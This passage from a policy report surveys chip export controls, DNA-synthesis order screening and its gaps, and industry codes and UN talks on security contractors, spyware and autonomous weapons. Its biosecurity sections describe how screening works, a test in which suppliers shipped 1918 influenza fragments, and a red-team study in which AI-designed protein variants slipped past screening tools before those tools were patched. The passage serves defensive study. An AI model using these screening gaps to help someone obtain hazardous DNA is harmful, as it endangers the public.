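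Controls on shipments still left a gap, because a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in another country. BIS addressed this with a rule that it published and put into force on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers, and if the operator will not explain, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

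This supports the claim that physical controls can work faster than an international list. BIS could bring the rule into force in a day because it needed no other state's agreement and only a few companies sell the chips. But more than four years passed between the first broad controls and a rule on renting, so the power to act quickly did not ensure a quick response. Chip controls also work mainly by limiting future training and large-scale use, so they do little about a published model that someone can run on hardware they already own.

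The rule took effect quickly, which left companies less time to point out mistakes. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect, whereas in 2015 it asked for comments first. Holland & Knight warned that the rule would immediately disrupt Israeli chip designers who did not already have American approval, because designers based in Israel cannot qualify for the rule's automatic authorisation.

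## Screening of DNA orders by manufacturers

DNA synthesis is a physical bottleneck in biology too. Anyone can download the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses, but they must turn a sequence into DNA to use it. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised manufacturers, which build it chemically from the sequence a customer sends. Since no treaty provides for inspections in biology, the manufacturer may be the only outsider who sees what a laboratory is about to work with. Some manufacturers began checking their orders in the early 2000s, years before any government asked them to.

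### From order to delivery

Suppose a university vaccine laboratory orders a gene from a virus on the American list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most strictly. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe the protocol that the main manufacturers share. Under it, the order goes through five steps:

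1. The laboratory gives its institution, address and contact details, and the company checks the name against government lists of barred customers.
2. Software compares the DNA with a database of regulated pathogens and with public collections of sequences. It also works out which protein the DNA would produce and compares that.
3. If the software finds a worrying match, a specialist decides whether to accept the order, look further into the customer or reject the order.
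4. Because the gene comes from a regulated virus, the company confirms independently that the laboratory is genuine and asks what the gene is for.
5. The company ships the DNA or refuses the order. If it suspects a crime, it can contact the FBI. It keeps its records for eight years.

The vaccine laboratory would probably get the gene it ordered after a delay. A buyer with a private address and no research record should fail at the fourth step.

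Screening depends heavily on the specialist's judgement. The 2024 version of the protocol advises companies to check that a customer seems knowledgeable and gives consistent answers. Reporting a customer is also commercially awkward, because laboratories trust manufacturers with unpublished work.

### False alarms

Most matches that raise concern are innocent, because dangerous organisms share genes with harmless relatives and many laboratories study dangerous organisms for good reasons. A specialist still has to review each match at the manufacturer's expense. The price of DNA has fallen steadily while specialists have remained expensive, so review takes a growing share of what a company earns from each order.

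The cost of false alarms takes a larger share of revenue when orders are cheaper. A hypothetical company that receives 100,000 orders a year, gets false alarms on 1% of them, and spends $100 reviewing each one would spend $100,000 a year on false alarms. That is 1% of revenue if the average order brings in $100, and 2% if it brings in $50. For a company that sells short strands of DNA at $10 an order, it is 10%, which could exceed the whole profit. In 2010 the US government gave two reasons for leaving short strands out of its screening guidance: they were difficult to screen, and they were harder to turn into a dangerous organism.

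False alarms also delay customers' experiments. Two free systems now reduce the cost of screening software: SecureDNA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019, and a program from IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva. SecureDNA screens orders in encrypted form, so customers do not have to reveal their designs.

### How the manufacturers organised

In 2002 scientists in New York State reported making live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian ordered a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome under an invented company name and had it delivered to a London house. That summer seven manufacturers formed a consortium to agree on common checks.

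Manufacturers wanted to prevent misuse and also to influence regulation. A 2004 American law had made it a crime, punishable by 25 years to life in prison, to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the virus used in smallpox vaccine. Manufacturers feared that filling an ordinary order could implicate them in a felony.

The first consortium relied on volunteers and became inactive. In 2007 five German companies formed another, which drafted a code requiring a human expert to examine suspicious matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, responded in 2009 with a cheaper method that omitted expert review. Critics said it would miss more threats, and the two companies withdrew it within months. On 19 November 2009 they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International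 Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required expert review. Eight days later the US government published largely similar draft guidance.

The consortium has said since at least 2017 that, by its own estimate, its members hold about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. That figure covers gene-length DNA, not the short strands that many laboratories buy. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese suppliers have 40% of the global market. If both figures measured the same market, consortium members would have to account for at least half of China's share. Some large Chinese companies are members, including BGI and Tsingke.

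Coverage looks lower if one counts companies instead of capacity. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, set a target of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. This suggests that many small suppliers do not yet do so. A buyer refused by one company can try another, so a few careless suppliers can undo much of the others' work.

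Benchtop synthesisers make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no DNA manufacturer sees the order. In 2026 the French company DNA Script announced distributors for its machine in Latin America, South Korea and Japan, and advertised that the machine makes short strands within hours. A synthesiser can screen its own jobs if its maker builds that in. But when the US government asked for comments on the subject in 2022, several respondents pointed out that the maker would also have to keep track of the machine for its whole life.

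### The 1918 influenza purchase

Edison and colleagues at MIT tested the voluntary system by placing orders with 38 suppliers for DNA fragments from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed some 50 million people, or from the gene for ricin, a poison. Law enforcement officials knew about the test. The buyer used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and gave the office address of a non-profit organisation with no laboratory. The researchers designed the orders so that a company fully applying the American guidance of the time should have recognised them.

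Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped DNA. Only one asked for evidence that the research was authorised, and it asked only about ricin. It sent the influenza fragments without comment. Together the suppliers sent enough material to cover the virus's genome several times over. Producing a live virus from it would still require considerable skill.

The researchers ordered again from eight American companies outside the consortium, several weeks after officials had expected to speak to the suppliers. All eight shipped influenza fragments without checking who the buyer was.

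The test did not show how many companies failed to recognise the sequences and how many recognised them but shipped anyway. Several consortium members later told the researchers that they had recognised the sequences but shipped them because American law restricts the virus's complete DNA, not fragments of it, and each fragment was harmless alone. None of them could know what the same customer had ordered from other companies. Better software would not have changed what these companies did, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the law and companies' incentives than about how well screening software works. It also did not include Chinese suppliers.

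Esvelt helped start SecureDNA, so he has an interest in wider screening, though the system is free. His views do not affect the result, which is based on whether the companies shipped the orders.

### Proteins designed by AI

A second test examined the screening software itself. Most of this software looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, but AI can now design proteins that do not exist in nature. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, Science, October 2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to generate variants of hazardous proteins and ran them through four screening tools. The team generated more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and thousands passed undetected.

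The team alerted the makers of the tools, who updated their software before the study came out. GlobalSpec reported that in a second trial the tools caught 97% of the variants the team judged most dangerous.

All of this took place on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked. A later laboratory study with harmless substitute proteins suggested that the AI tools it tested might not be good enough to design proteins that both worked and got past the updated software.

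In July 2026 the team published a harder test, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). They cut 5,505 hazardous sequences, nearly all AI designs that most of the tools had already recognised, into about 700,000 fragments. Two of the four tools still performed well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), one missed many fragments, and one raised too many false alarms. Newer versions of the latter two did better.

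Several of the researchers worked for companies that make or use such tools, which gave them a reason to present the tools favourably, but they reported the weak results as well as the good ones. They expect the method to become less effective as AI design improves, because a new protein could eventually do the same harm while barely resembling anything in a database. Software that predicts what a sequence does, rather than what it resembles, is not ready for use.

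The 2025 repair went fairly smoothly because the researchers, the toolmakers and the large manufacturers all wanted it, and it consisted of new software. Nothing similar happened after the influenza purchase. A manufacturer could not change the legal status of fragments, and it would have lost customers by asking more questions.

### Why manufacturers asked for regulation

A manufacturer that screens orders has to pay for software and specialists, delay some orders and refuse others, so a rival that doesn't screen can sell faster and more cheaply. Consortium members repeatedly told Edison and colleagues that they would lose the customer if they delayed a legal order to verify the research behind it. Gammack, the head of a DNA company, made the same complaint in 2026 in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writing that screening "occasionally requires a company to turn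 away revenue" and that suppliers that skip it may win the order. AI companies describe a similar pressure.

A binding rule would remove most of that disadvantage by imposing the cost on every manufacturer. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks, two large American companies, endorsed bills in Congress that would require screening. In June 2026, leaders of DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

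A rule could also favour large companies over small ones, as opponents of the chemical treaty argued in 1997. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, acknowledge that risk and propose public standards and a larger market for outside screening services to help smaller suppliers. Free software also weakens the objection, though a small company would still have to pay someone to review the matches.

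France provides some evidence that a legal duty changes behaviour. After it became widely known in 2024 that French rules covered certain DNA fragments, Edison and colleagues saw a marked rise in the use of screening tools among suppliers with French customers. Some of these suppliers had declined free tools before. The researchers give no figures, but the rise's timing and the fact that it was limited to companies serving France suggest that the law caused it.

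Governments face the same problem as the companies, because a country that regulates alone may put its own manufacturers at a disadvantage. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the paper describing SecureDNA, argues that free automatic screening could make reluctant governments more willing to regulate.

### American policy from 2010 to 2026

In December 2006 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended common screening standards and proposed requiring federally funded scientists to buy from companies that met them. The government took almost two decades to adopt the purchasing requirement.

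The Department of Health and Human Services issued its first guidance in October 2010, asking makers of double-stranded DNA, the form used for whole genes, to check customers and sequences. Compliance was voluntary, but a 2015 study found that most companies complied. The department turned down requests for an official database of dangerous sequences because scientists could not yet reliably predict from a sequence whether it would cause disease. Officials began revising the guidance in 2018, let the work lapse and restarted it in 2020. The new guidance, issued in October 2023, covered RNA, shorter strands and benchtop machines, but remained voluntary.

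President Biden's order on AI, issued the same month, led to the first requirement. The White House science office released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) in April 2024 and revised it in September. From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that declared they were following the framework. Nobody could yet check those declarations. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order before the agencies had produced the technical standards and tests it called for.

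On 5 May 2025, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to start, Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He asked for stronger enforcement and for a way to cover research that receives no federal funding, which *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts at about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. The deadline passed in August 2025, and for more than a year companies did not know which rules would apply.

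The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main terms:

- Federally funded life scientists must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
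- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers and screening systems by trying to get past them.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

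The policy will correct two weaknesses of the 2024 framework by having NIST check suppliers' claims and by penalizing violations. Companies will also no longer each have to decide which sequences are dangerous, a change they asked for in 2020. But the requirements take full effect only in October 2027, and NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide.

Scientists who had pressed for screening mostly welcomed the policy but found gaps in it. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt thought the minimum length still left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require makers to buy back older ones. Biologists can also alter organisms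 without ordering synthetic DNA.

The largest gap is that a supplier that sells only to privately funded customers has no duty to screen, and one that also serves federally funded customers may screen only those. So the manufacturers' complaint about unfair competition still holds for part of the market. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening, but neither had become law by early December 2026. NTI wants the next Congress to merge them into a law that covers every supplier.

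### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain published guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023. It addresses suppliers, users and makers of benchtop machines, but Mehta and Hopkins still described it as voluntary in October 2026. The European Commission went further in December 2025 by proposing a Biotech Act, under which member states would audit suppliers according to risk.

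| | Who must comply | Penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded life scientists and the suppliers that sell to them | Loss of funding, with up to five years' ineligibility | In force in stages until October 2027 |
| Britain | Nobody, since the guidance is voluntary | None | Published in October 2024 |
| European Union | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |

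Of the three, only the European proposal would remove, across a whole market, the cost advantage of not screening. Until it becomes law, European suppliers are subject mainly to national rules such as France's, their own commitments and the demands of American customers.

Those demands could matter a good deal because American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and a foreign company that wants their business would have to meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. Their estimate assumes that a rule would cover the whole American market, which none yet does, and that foreign companies would apply the same checks to customers elsewhere.

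China has no national rule or guidance on screening, although about 34% of the world's suppliers are there, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. ChinaTalk suggests that the US and Chinese governments put screening on the agenda of their talks on AI, since it places little burden on AI developers and neither country has a strong reason to oppose it. BGI and Tsingke belong to the consortium, which shows that Chinese companies can accept the same protocol as American ones. Sharing information about suspicious customers would be harder, because each government would have to tell the other whom it suspected.

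## Companies in talks and codes on security contractors, cyber tools and autonomous weapons

DNA manufacturers wrote their own screening rules, and governments added theirs later. For armed guards, hacking tools and military AI, governments have tried two main ways of involving companies. One is to admit them to negotiations between states, usually as observers who may speak but not vote. The other is to encourage them to sign a code of conduct. A code creates no legal duty, but a company that doesn't follow it can lose customers who insist on it.

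### The Montreux Document and the contractors' code

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater, working for the US State Department, opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad and killed 17 Iraqi civilians. Iraqi courts could not try them because the American occupation authority had given foreign contractors immunity. An American jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

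Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross started talks between governments about security contractors in 2006. In September 2008, 17 states, including the United States, Iraq and China, endorsed the resulting Montreux Document. The OSCE, a European security organisation, files the text under arms control in its document library (*Montreux Document on Pertinent International Legal Obligations and Good Practices for States*), although security contractors sell services rather than weapons.

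The Montreux Document restates the legal duties that states already have and adds about 70 good practices, such as checking a company's past conduct before hiring it. It sets out separate expectations for the state that hires a company, the state where the company works and the state where it is based. It creates no new law. Nearly 60 states now support it.

The companies needed a text of their own, and in November 2010, 58 of them signed an International Code of Conduct. It limits when guards may use force, bans torture and human trafficking, and requires companies to vet and train their staff. Signing did not subject companies to outside checks, and about 700 had signed by 2013. That September, governments, companies and civil society groups founded the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in Geneva to oversee the code. Members had to pay fees and accept monitoring, and only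 about 135 companies, less than a fifth of the signatories, joined at the start.

The three groups that founded the association each hold four of the twelve seats on its board. Eight governments and 60 civil society groups belonged to the association in late 2025.

### Certification and complaints

To become certified, a security company first hires an accredited auditor to check it against one of three recognised standards, two for work on land and one for work at sea. ICoCA's *Certification* explains that the association then examines the company's policies. After that, the association relies on the company's regular self-assessments and on its own monitoring.

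A certificate lasts three years and may cover only part of a company's business. For example, ICoCA (2025) renewed the certificate of Triple Canopy, an American contractor, for its services in Iraq and Kuwait. Triple Canopy belongs to the group that also took over Blackwater's successor company.

Companies can join ICoCA before they are ready for an audit. The association admitted NEC Security Services, of Uganda, as a transitional member after reviewing the company's policies and procedures, and gave it until the end of 2026 to obtain full certification (ICoCA, 2024). At the end of October 2025, the association had 177 companies, but only 85 were certified. Another 22 were transitional members, and the remaining 70 were affiliates, which commit to the code without a certificate (ICoCA, 2025).

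Anyone who believes a company has broken the code can complain to the association. The association usually refers the person to the company's own grievance procedure first, and takes up the case if that procedure is inadequate. The board can recommend a remedy and can suspend or expel a company that refuses to correct a violation, but it cannot order compensation or put anyone on trial.

In 2025 the association received nine complaints against security companies, had seven open concerns about compliance and expelled no members. That could mean that the members behaved well, or that the association is slow to punish the companies whose fees help pay for it. Nine complaints is a small number for companies working in 106 countries and territories, but people mistreated by guards may not know the code exists. The association also has little money to look for abuses. Its 2025 budget was 1.9 million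 Swiss francs, or about 10,700 francs for each company.

In December 2024 the association did its first field-based review, at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania. UN human rights experts had mentioned the certified company that guards the mine in a letter that April about alleged abuses there. The association's staff interviewed guards, managers, police and local residents and found no credible evidence against the company. But the review covered only the private guards, whereas campaigners have mostly blamed the Tanzanian police for the deaths at North Mara. The association gave its detailed report to the security company and to Barrick, the mine's owner. Outsiders have only a summary, so the favourable verdict is hard for them to assess.

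### Why buyers gave the code force

Companies accepted certification partly because large customers began to ask for it. In 2013 the State Department announced it expected to require association membership from bidders for its next big contract to guard American diplomats. By then the Pentagon was writing PSC.1, the American standard for security companies, into its contracts. Switzerland went further with a law, in force since 2015, that requires security companies based there and working abroad to adopt the previously voluntary code.

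No such buyers backed the reactor exporters' code, and the project stopped in 2016. By contrast, ICoCA's company membership has grown by nearly 18% a year since 2022.

Buyers do not all ask for the same thing, though. ICoCA's *Private Security Companies*, a page meant to recruit members, says that governments require "Certification, Membership and Affiliation" in their bidding. The association's page on certification makes a weaker claim, that the Swiss, British and American governments, along with companies such as Philip Morris and Syngenta, treat membership or certification as "required or preferred". A company can therefore win some contracts without passing an audit.

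The companies that worried people most never joined the code. One was Wagner, the Russian mercenary company that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Its most important customer, the Russian state, has not endorsed the Montreux Document and did not want to buy only from certified firms. Wagner also sold combat, whereas the code covers guarding and similar services.

Most governments have not joined the association either. The eight members are Australia, Canada, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain, the United States and Uruguay. Iraq is not a member, although more of the association's companies work there than in any other country and it was among the first to endorse the Montreux Document.

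The association is considering extending the code to new kinds of company. It wants to develop ways to monitor technology firms that provide security services, and a student research group that worked with it recommended covering companies that test military technology in war zones. Some of those companies would be hard to recruit because their customers are armed forces, which have so far shown little interest in asking for a certificate.

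### Microsoft's proposed convention

In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention". Governments would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure such as power grids, and to report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding them. An independent body, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and name the states behind them.

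Smith's complaint about hoarding soon looked justified. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked computers in some 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. It spread through a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had exploited for years before telling Microsoft. Microsoft had a commercial interest in stopping such hoarding, but its customers also stood to benefit.

Governments did not take up the proposal. One obstacle was checking compliance. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* notes that inspections could expose a state's hacking tools and the gaps in its defences, an acute case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Malicious software is also easy to copy, so a state that destroyed its stock in front of inspectors could restore it within hours. The study favours rules on behaviour over rules on technology, with separate agreements for particular threats.

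Microsoft had more success with other companies. Thirty-four companies, including Cisco, Facebook, Nokia and Oracle, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord in April 2018. They promised to protect all their customers, not to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises", to help users defend themselves, and to work together on security. The accord now has more than 150 signatories. Apple, Google and Amazon did not sign at the start, and neither did any Russian or Chinese company.

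The accord's promise not to help with attacks comes closest to arms control, but its loose wording lets each company decide for itself who is innocent. The accord has no audits or complaints procedure, and no buyer comparable to the State Department requires membership. Most signatories sell software or equipment that customers need to trust, so they had little reason to help with attacks anyway. The accord is therefore much weaker evidence than the contractors' code that a code can change what companies do.

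### Vetoes at the UN cyber talks

States have discussed rules for cyber operations at the UN since 2004. The early groups had no more than 25 states and met in private. A group open to every state began work in 2019, and companies and campaigners hoped to attend. When they applied for accreditation in 2022, Russia blocked more than two dozen organisations, and Ukraine blocked a few Russian ones.

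A permanent body, the Global Mechanism on ICT security, replaced the temporary groups in 2026. (ICT is the UN's term for information and communications technology.) States agreed in its founding text to engage outsiders in a "systematic, sustained and substantive manner", but they kept the power to exclude them one by one. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, describe how this works:

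- An organisation applies for accreditation, and any state may object.
- One objection is enough to block it, whatever other states think.
- The objecting state is asked to give the chair a general reason, but only "on a voluntary basis".
- The chair can spend up to three months trying to persuade the state to withdraw its objection. The organisation has no formal appeal.

Of the 92 organisations that applied for 2026, 50 were excluded. Russia objected to 43 of them, and a few other states made further objections. The 43 included universities, think tanks, cybersecurity companies and civil society groups from Europe, the Americas, Asia and Oceania. In almost every case the objecting state gave no reason. Hakmeh and Kaspar infer from these numbers that Russia has a blanket policy. They have a stake in the matter, since both their organisations were among those excluded, but Russia objected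 to such a wide range of organisations that individual security concerns are an unlikely explanation.

Excluded groups can still send written comments and hold events around the meetings, and experts are meant to take part in two informal working groups, one on cyber threats and one on helping countries build their defences. Hakmeh and Kaspar think these channels are worth protecting but do not replace a seat at the meetings, because delegations have often settled their positions by the time outsiders can react to a text.

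UN bodies can be more open than this. Under the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which sets rules for exports of conventional weapons, non-governmental organisations can join the working groups that prepare most of the guidance. The Stimson Center credits those groups with extensive toolkits and reporting guidelines. But the groups interpret an existing treaty, while the cyber talks are still deciding what states may do to each other, so governments have more reason to limit who takes part in them.

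### Spyware and the Pall Mall Process

In February 2024 Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process, a separate effort on commercial hacking tools. It covers spyware, hackers for hire and the trade in software flaws. More than twenty governments and about a dozen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and BAE Systems, signed the opening declaration. Since no UN accreditation committee was involved, no state could veto a company's attendance.

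The first result, in April 2025, was a code of practice for states. It recommends that they license exports of intrusive tools, set legal limits on their own use of them, and favor responsible vendors when buying. More than twenty states endorsed the code, which is voluntary and does not bind vendors. Its sponsors left standards for the industry to a later stage.

The best-known spyware sellers, such as NSO Group and Intellexa, did not sign the 2024 Pall Mall declaration. The companies that signed were mostly potential victims of spyware, or security firms that study and report software flaws. Israel, home to NSO and several of its competitors, did not sign either. Wassenaar members had already listed such tools for export control in 2013, while the Pall Mall code is meant to influence what governments do when they buy or license them.

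The contractors' code suggests that governments might bring spyware sellers into a similar code by refusing to buy from companies that have not passed an audit. Governments are the main customers for both advanced spyware and guards in war zones. In March 2023, President Biden barred US federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had misused. Requiring audits would be harder than imposing such a ban, because an auditor checking whether a vendor's customers had spied on journalists would need to know whom they had targeted, which police and intelligence agencies rarely disclose.

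So far a private lawsuit has done more to restrain NSO than any code. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, sued NSO for breaking into the service, and in May 2025 a jury awarded Meta about $168 million. A judge later cut the sum to about $4 million but forbade NSO to target WhatsApp again. Meta could sue because the attacks passed through its own service. It would be much harder for a journalist to sue in a country whose government controls the courts.

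### How the consensus rule works for autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons use sensors and software to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention's protocols cover particular weapons, including landmines and blinding lasers, and states can add new ones.

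CCW meetings decide everything by consensus, including the agenda and the rules of procedure, so one party can stop a meeting before it starts. Many other international bodies can settle disputes over such matters by a vote. In Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible".

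The consensus rule also applies to the convention's working groups. Under the mandate reproduced by the United Nations (2025), a group of government experts was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". A state that did not want a treaty could therefore weaken the experts' text, then block the mandate to negotiate, and finally block the treaty.

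The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their report on 4 September 2026. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that the laws of war apply, requires human judgement and control, and lists ways to reduce risks. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called this "a monumental result" at a meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

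At that meeting, Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Austria replied, in effect, that another round of discussion would settle nothing and that the November conference had to authorise negotiations.

In a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for treaty negotiations. The five against were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. China was among the nine that abstained. Such a majority is enough to pass a resolution in the General Assembly, but in the CCW a single state's objection could outweigh it.

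### The dispute over observers

Russia had been objecting to observers at CCW meetings for years. In November 2023 it argued that they should speak only in informal session (Varella and Acheson 2023, *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*). In November 2024 it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers' participation (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). States agreed to meet informally that year, and the public livestream ended before they discussed substantive issues, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. By late 2025 states seemed to have trouble finding anyone willing to preside over the next conference, which Reaching Critical Will thought unsurprising after so many procedural disputes.

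Russia's main target was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Shortly before the 2026 conference, Russia set its terms at two smaller meetings on mines and unexploded munitions. Observers could speak only in one slot at the end of the day and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any state complained that they had broken this rule, the whole slot would end.

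Ireland called the terms "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany objected that they would take power away from the meeting's president, and Britain objected that an end-of-day slot implied observers had nothing to add. The United States, which like Russia opposed a treaty, also objected to the terms. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

The terms would not even have stopped the criticism, because all 27 EU members are parties to the convention and can condemn the war themselves. The Red Cross, universities and campaigners had the most to lose, because they have no other way to speak in a formal session.

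### What the November 2026 conference agreed

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day over the same issue. Much of the bargaining that followed took place in private. Delegates started from a draft by Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, that would have provided 15 days of negotiation a year in 2027 and 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted 25 days and a finished draft by the end of 2027, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

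The wording weakened steadily over the last two days. Løvold, who favours a treaty, followed the changes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026):

| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" proposed instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol" |
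| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 text, and the final version dropped both. Delegates had heard that the Russian ambassador lacked instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States' role is less clear: it opposed binding rules, and Løvold says it helped Russia weaken the text, but he attributes the last-minute refusals to Russia. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told reporters only that "some delegations" had objected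 to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Any binding protocol will again need consensus, so Russia and the United States can still block one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible, Anews reported. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one. The procedural dispute also kept the conference from reviewing how well states were applying the existing protocols.

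Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can negotiate it outside the CCW. Governments did that with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after campaigners had built public pressure for a ban. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* points out that weaker agreements often came first, and that the CCW's disappointing landmine rules prepared the way for the full ban. Governments twice failed to reach consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. The secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway and others to prepare a similar route for autonomous weapons.

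A treaty made without the United States and Russia would leave their arms makers free to continue. Neither country has joined the landmine or cluster munitions conventions. Such a treaty could still influence companies elsewhere, because its members would have to pass laws to implement it. A manufacturer that exports to many countries might also find it simpler to follow one standard.

### The small part of arms and AI companies

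Companies had little visible part in the Geneva talks. When in den Bosch presented his group's report, he thanked the Red Cross, international organisations, civil society and academia for their expertise, but did not mention industry. The participants in an online consultation with observers in January 2026 were states outside the treaty, international organisations and civil society groups, according to Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

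Some of those observers' points concerned developers directly. They worried that the text paid too little attention to how often AI systems are updated, and argued that each update should come with new training and technical support. One participant wanted effective oversight of how these weapons are developed and of their supply chains. An engineer who maintains such systems could have told delegates what that would involve in practice.

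AI companies have sometimes tried to influence the talks from outside. In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, sent the CCW's members an open letter warning of an arms race in autonomous weapons. Most of their companies did not make weapons. Commercial AI and the military have since become more closely linked. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude in the war against Iran, and that many drones in Ukraine now steer themselves over the last 500 metres.

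Established arms makers can rely on their governments, which buy their products and mostly want to keep their options open. Mother Jones notes that arms-producing states, including the United States, Israel and Russia, opposed binding rules. This does not prove that manufacturers lobbied for that position, since the armed forces of those countries want the weapons for their own reasons and their defence ministries would need little persuasion from companies.

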